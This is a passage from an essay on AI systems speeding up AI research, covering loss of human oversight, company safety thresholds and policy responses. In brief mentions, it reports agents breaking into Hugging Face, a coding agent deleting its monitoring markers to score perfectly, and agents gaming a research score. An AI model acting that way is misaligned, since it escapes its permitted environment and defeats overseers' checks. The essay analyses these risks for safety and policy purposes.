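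These experiments used fairly small models, most of the traits were harmless, and no model designed its successor. An AI that did design its successor might influence it much more directly than through a hidden pattern in a list of numbers, because it could choose the data, write the tests and decide which version to keep.

### People leaving the research process

People find faults in AI systems partly because they are present while the systems are being built. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to recognise them. A researcher who reads a summary of an experiment instead of running it can miss odd results that the summary leaves out, and after a few years may no longer know what to ask.

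When AI development speeds up, people can review a smaller share of the changes. Suppose a company's staff can carefully review 1,000 changes to its models and code each month, and people and AI together make 2,000. The staff can review half of them. If the number of changes rises tenfold and the staff's capacity stays the same, they can review only 5%.

AI can help with the reviewing, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rely on it for oversight, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. If the reviewer and the designer are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots.

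Experts disagree about how new this is. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says, in effect, that companies are now much closer to removing people from the process. He calls full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

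Thickstun is right that AI assistance alone is not new, but for most of its history people still chose the experiments and interpreted the results. At Anthropic, Claude now leads about a quarter of the research and development, under human supervision. How much staff still understand depends on how closely they supervise that work, and the percentage doesn't measure how closely they do.

### Fewer chances to learn from mild failures

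Developers have learned a lot from models that misbehaved but were too weak to do much harm. A more serious warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI systems acting outside their intended environment.

Such warnings are useful only if there is time to act on them before much stronger models arrive. Ord argues that if each new model is a larger leap, society loses the chance to learn from models of intermediate power. If a model tries to hide its mistakes but does it badly, its developers have a chance to fix the problem. With larger leaps, the first model that tries may already be good at it.

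The size of each leap depends on both the pace of progress and the generation time. If a generation always takes three months, five years of progress at the old pace would look like this:

| Pace | Time taken | Generations | Progress per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 60 months | 20 | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 30 months | 10 | 6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 6 months | 2 | 30 months |

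Developers could keep the leaps small by shortening each generation, but to fit all 20 generations into six months, they would have to finish one about every nine days. Each model would be only slightly stronger than the last, but people would have just nine days to learn from it, and there would be more chances for faults to pass from one model to the next. Keeping the leaps small while preserving the time between them requires slowing the overall pace.

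The public might see larger leaps between models than a developer's staff do, because the developer may use several generations internally before it releases one. The public would then have no experience with the models in between. A large leap could also put one developer far ahead, and Chan and colleagues warn that rival states might take or threaten pre-emptive action to avoid falling behind.

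### Faster defences and slower deployment

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the danger could be smaller. AI could speed up safety research and other protective work. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI might help defenders find and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers can exploit them. They cite one safety research problem on which AI systems working alone have already found better solutions than human experts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems if AI takes over safety research early enough relative to capabilities research.

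A developer can measure within hours whether a new method trains a model faster, but finding out whether a model would behave well in an untested situation may take far longer. If AI is most useful where results are easy to check, it will probably speed up work on capabilities before work on safety. Some safety work also has quick tests, so the gap could vary a great deal from one problem to another.

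If AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, society would have more time to respond. But AI research may be one of those fields, so people could stop understanding how models work while AI is still mediocre at most other jobs.

Even very capable AI might change the outside world slowly, because new technologies need physical experiments, specialised materials and sometimes approval from regulators. These delays would give governments and the public more time to deal with a dangerous invention or a sudden loss of jobs. They would do much less to protect the company developing the AI, where a new model can start work on its successor almost immediately.

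### Which dangers need a full explosion?

Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of these dangers. None of them requires capabilities to head towards infinity, or even an acceleration that sustains itself. Time pressure grows in proportion to the pace of progress, so it has already risen at Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in speed.

For the leaps between generations of AI to get larger, the pace of progress only has to rise faster than the time between generations shrinks. A single unusually strong model would be enough to produce a larger leap, even if progress then returned to normal.

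Whether people lose their understanding of the models depends mainly on how much of the research AI does. If a company replaced its researchers with AI systems that worked at the same speed, progress would not accelerate, but within a few years there might be nobody left who understood the models. Models could also inherit faults without fast progress, as soon as one model has enough influence over the training of the next, though slow progress would give people more time to find the faults.

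A full explosion would be worse mainly because all these problems would occur at once. Dozens of generations might pass between careful inspections, or one generation might make years' worth of progress, while the people responsible for stopping the process understood less and less of it.

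## Starting safety research before the need is clear

Good's condition was that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Someone must make the machine docile before it can explain this, so at least part of the work on control must be done before the machine exists. People would also need some way to check the explanation, since it might be a trick if the machine were not docile.

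Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". James Barrat points out, in a Gizmodo excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote Good almost always leave this out. Barrat also found that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

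### Steps that must come in order

Adding people doesn't always make research faster, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, to find out whether a training method keeps a model honest, researchers have to train a model with it, look for failures, work out what caused them and then change the method.

Suppose that making powerful AI safe takes eight years of steps that must be done in order, and that clear warning comes two years before the danger. Work must then begin six years before the warning. If it begins at the warning, researchers will have finished only two of the eight years' work when the danger arrives. Hiring more people won't make up the lost time. Forty people working for two years put in as much labour as ten working for eight, but they get through only a quarter of the sequence.

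But if the sequential work takes four years and the warning comes five years ahead, nobody needs to start early. The argument for a head start therefore depends on the work taking a long time even with plenty of staff, and on the warning being short. Nobody knows how long either will be, but one example suggests that the work can take several years. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, and it took about five years of further work before OpenAI used a version of it in ChatGPT. That method made models more helpful and better behaved, but it did not solve alignment.

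### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no clear warning of human-level AI would come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as when alone, regardless of what the others did, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

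People in a group look at one another to decide whether something is an emergency, while everyone tries to look calm. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no event that would make it socially safe to react.

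He also doubted that experts would foresee the danger. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Experts tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard it looks with current tools, but those tools improve. Their forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. In a survey of AI researchers published in 2017, one group estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every occupation instead, gave the same odds for 121 years.

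These examples show that forecasts are unreliable, but Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were too pessimistic. Good was too optimistic when he guessed that an explosion would happen in 1978. A safety programme that began when Good first sounded confident would have started about half a century too soon.

In 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed that people watch for "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. One of his was a program that could formulate its own learning problems. This would answer Yudkowsky only if the canaries appeared long before the danger did. If safety research takes eight years and a canary appears only two years before the danger, waiting for the canary would leave too little time for the research.

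### When labour is worth most

Even if some work must start early, it doesn't follow that all of it should. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when a year of work on a distant risk does the most good. He identified five effects:

| Effect | Favours work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later | People see a risk more clearly as it gets closer |
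| Course setting | Earlier | A field is easier to redirect before it has grown |
| Self-improvement | Earlier | Better skills and methods help with all later work |
| Growth | Earlier | New recruits have more years in which to contribute |
| Serial depth | Earlier | Some steps can't begin until others are finished |

Growing the field can contribute far more than direct work. If a researcher spends a year training two people who would not otherwise have joined, and each works in the field for ten years, that year has produced twenty years of labour. But the gain shrinks as the risk approaches, and it disappears if nearsightedness leads the recruits to work on the wrong problem.

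Ord recommended spending more of the next decade on setting the field's direction, building skills and expanding the field. He expected more of the direct research on particular risks to come later. That decade ended in 2024, so the period in which he expected more direct research has begun.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. One person may have to plan for a single date, but a field can divide its people between work that produces useful results within two years and work that needs ten.

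### The case against an early start

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could usefully work on that problem when people had not yet set foot on the planet. He also thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that automation would soon destroy.

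History partly supports his first point. In the 2010s, some researchers in the small field of AI safety studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Language models don't work that way, and the researchers who continue this theoretical work admit that it offers little practical advice so far.

Other early work has held up much better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote with colleagues in 2016, used a cleaning robot as its main example. One of its problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The problem also occurs in very different systems, such as the coding agent that got a perfect score by deleting its own monitoring markers. A decade after the paper, reward hacking still has no cure. Early researchers could identify a problem years before the systems that would have it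 existed, but they may have needed those systems to make much progress on it.

Ng's second point is about the attention of politicians and journalists, which is limited even when research money is not. It applies least to work that is useful whether or not AI progress runs away. For example, a company that records what its AI agents do can use the records to catch ordinary fraud as well as a model that tampers with its successor.

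In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They object to drastic policies designed for a single scenario, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. If the scenario turns out to be wrong, that restriction will have concentrated power and left society dependent on those companies' safeguards. They prefer *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand many kinds of shocks through measures such as better computer security, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty.

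Much of this would help in an intelligence explosion too. But resilience relies on seeing a problem, absorbing the damage and adapting, and a fast succession of models leaves less time for each. The slow spread of AI through the economy also doesn't slow a company that uses its own models to build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore strongest against misuse and economic disruption, and weakest against a fault that passes from one model to the next before anyone outside the company knows about it.

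Early concern about AI risk can also speed up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he helped found Anthropic to show that a company could build AI carefully and to push others to do the same. This works best if the company is ahead, and he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes the strategy has been worth it. But a company founded out of concern about AI risk now has the best-documented acceleration of AI research in the world, and that is a serious drawback to weigh against whatever it has done for safety.

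### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

If AI is about to do most AI research, it might also do the safety research. People could then wait and leave the problem to a workforce that is larger, faster and perhaps better than they are.

The best published result so far, which Chan and colleagues cite, concerns *weak-to-strong* training. This method imitates people supervising a machine more capable than they are. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers measure how much of the gap the training closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one could get 80%, the strong model closes half the gap by scoring 70%.

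In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, or a score of 64.6% in the example above. The agents recovered 97%, or a score of 79.4%, after about 800 hours of combined work costing roughly $18,000. Their best method worked nearly as well on new mathematics tasks but much less well on programming. It brought no clear gain when the researchers tried it on one of Anthropic's production models. Some of the agents also tried to game the score.

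The agents succeeded at a problem with a clear score, which many safety questions lack. If researchers use a poor test instead, faster agents will find ways to pass it sooner without necessarily answering the safety question.

Whether waiting is safe also depends on how much the safety work speeds up compared with everything else. Suppose the danger is ten years away at the old pace of AI progress, and the safety work takes eight years in sequence. The last column assumes that half of this work can't go any faster, perhaps because it involves long trials or outside reviewers:

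| Pace of AI progress | Years until the danger | Speed-up needed if all safety work can go faster | Speed-up needed in the other half if only half can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | none | none |
| 2 times | 5 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 2.4 times | impossible |
| 10 times | 1 | 8 times | impossible |

In the last two rows, the slow half alone takes four years, which is longer than the time available. Even if AI labour solved the rest of the problem overnight, people would still be late unless they had already begun the slow half.

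William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar conclusion about society's other preparations. They agree that leaving many problems to advanced AI makes sense. But some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will close, before AI is good enough or trustworthy enough to help. For example, countries may be more willing to agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one country is far ahead, it has little reason to sign even an excellent treaty drafted by its AI systems.

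People can't rely on the first automated safety researchers to check themselves, so people have to do at least that part of the research before they hand over the rest.

### Thresholds that serve as alarms

AI companies have tried to build fire alarms of their own. They write down in advance what a model or a trend would have to look like before they must do more about safety. All three of the leading American developers have thresholds for AI that does AI research. The table shows Anthropic's current version and the 2025 versions of the other two:

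| Company | Threshold for pace | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI helps to double the pace of progress | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

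A company moving at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold, fall far short of OpenAI's, and might meet Google DeepMind's, which has no number. The required responses also differ. OpenAI's framework calls the level in the table "Critical" and commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A lower level, "High", requires stronger security but not a halt, and applies to models that help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

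Anthropic's threshold appears in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the details. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two, which is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, and with what it would expect without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects a doubling that hasn't happened yet.

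Two honest people could look at the same chart and disagree about whether progress had sped up enough to set off the alarm, because they chose different baselines. If a company's index score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 29, its pace has almost doubled. But measured against its best sustained run before AI helped, which was 18 points a year, its pace is only 1.6 times as fast.

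### How the alarm sounded in 2026

Evidence for such a threshold arrives late, because a benchmark score measures research that has already happened. Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR is also finding these capabilities harder to measure.

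METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for automated research.

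That report covered models up to 15 July. In public, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

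Anthropic disclosed the rest in its paperwork for selling shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its finding that the pace had roughly doubled on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to a document dated 9 November, the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

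This fits Yudkowsky's description of smoke under the door quite well. The people best placed to judge disagreed about July, the public could not see most of the evidence, and the final judgement appeared where few people would look. But a warning did come, within about four months of the disputed date. Allowing a company to act on what it expects was a good design choice because waiting for conclusive benchmark results would have taken longer.

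The planned response to crossing the threshold is more worrying. Anthropic's policy calls for the company to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone. The plan Zinner describes doesn't require the company to slow down. The company can also change the threshold, as it did between its February and August reports. That can be reasonable, because early thresholds were guesses, but a threshold gives little warning if the company changes it every time it is reached.

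### Preparing before the acceleration

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, and warnings are likely to be short and doubtful. They recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

The first is visibility, because the systems that matter most work inside companies before anyone else can use them. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't say what to report. Chan and colleagues want standard reports to governments and auditors on how likely an explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people still oversee the research. Companies would report how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Ord's proposal that laboratories report their generation times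 would fit here. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

The second priority is being able to steer and constrain automated research. Governments could let a company continue only if it monitors its automated research properly, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and require risky tests to take place on isolated networks. They could steer research by funding alignment work with prizes, tax incentives or computing time. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share incident reports, develop ways to verify agreements and rehearse a crisis in war games, so that a rival's sudden lead is less likely to start a conflict.

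The third is preparing for the effects, such as by making emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, developing better medical defences against engineered viruses, and setting rules to ensure that AI used by governments obeys the law. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so they have the same timing problem as sequential research.

These proposals differ in how much they depend on the forecast. Reporting and medical defences would be worth having even if AI progress levelled off tomorrow, and they resemble the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A power to pause data centres is harder to justify, because it costs more and a government could abuse it. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the proposals came with an acknowledgement that an explosion is far from certain. That uncertainty is a good reason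 to prepare the costly measures in advance but use them only when the evidence justifies it.

### Proposals to slow down

Some proposals go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. Hinton, Bengio and many others signed the statement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Anthropic argued in its June 2026 report for keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development.

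Amodei has since asked for a slower pace but not a stop. In his first essay on the subject, in the autumn of 2026, he proposed evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety. In November he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, general pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encourages similar steps. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

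Amodei rejects a pause because he considers it infeasible and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If faster AI progress would bring a cure five years sooner, slowing it would also mean five more years of deaths from the disease. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly written rule to slow every company except one it favours. Unless a pause covers chips as well as training, hardware would keep accumulating, and progress could jump when the pause ended.

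Amodei runs a company that profits from continuing, so his view that stopping is infeasible deserves some suspicion. But the objection about rival states is valid, and the answer to it is verification. A country would have less reason to race if it could confirm that another's data centres were not running automated AI research. Nobody has the tools to do this reliably yet, and building them is slow, sequential work that would be useless if it started after the race was lost.

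A speed limit on AI progress would be hard to enforce because progress is hard to measure. If a law required companies to make less than two years' worth of progress at the old pace in a single year, someone would have to measure that pace while models were nearing the top scores on the best tests and the companies held most of the data. Under such a law, the dispute over whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 1.97 or 2 would have been about whether it had broken the law.

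### What is still worth starting

Now that AI is speeding up AI research, some of the old argument for starting early no longer applies. The first warning has come, so it is too late to start six years before it. Ng's objection is also much weaker, because researchers can now study the systems that do AI research, watch them cheat and test fixes on them. They are therefore much less likely to spend a decade working on the wrong kind of machine.

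The argument from growth depends on when AI replaces human researchers. A student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish around the end of 2031. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, that training will come too late to help. If a lack of chips or ideas stalls the process of AI improving AI, the student will finish in time. Since neither outcome is certain, it would be a mistake for the whole field to stop training people or to put most of its effort into training them.

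The case for starting slow safety work first has become stronger, because faster AI progress leaves less time for it, while trials, treaties, court cases and inspections take about as long as before. Problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and reliably can wait a little, because AI will probably be good at them soon. The work to start first includes verification between countries, legal powers over data centres, inspectors who understand the technology, and long-running tests of whether models behave the same when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.

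Yudkowsky's warning still applies to the next threshold, where progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell when that threshold is approaching, and a feedback loop just above it would at first look much like one just below it. Reporting rules would have to take effect some time before then, because outsiders need a record of earlier progress to detect a change in the trend.
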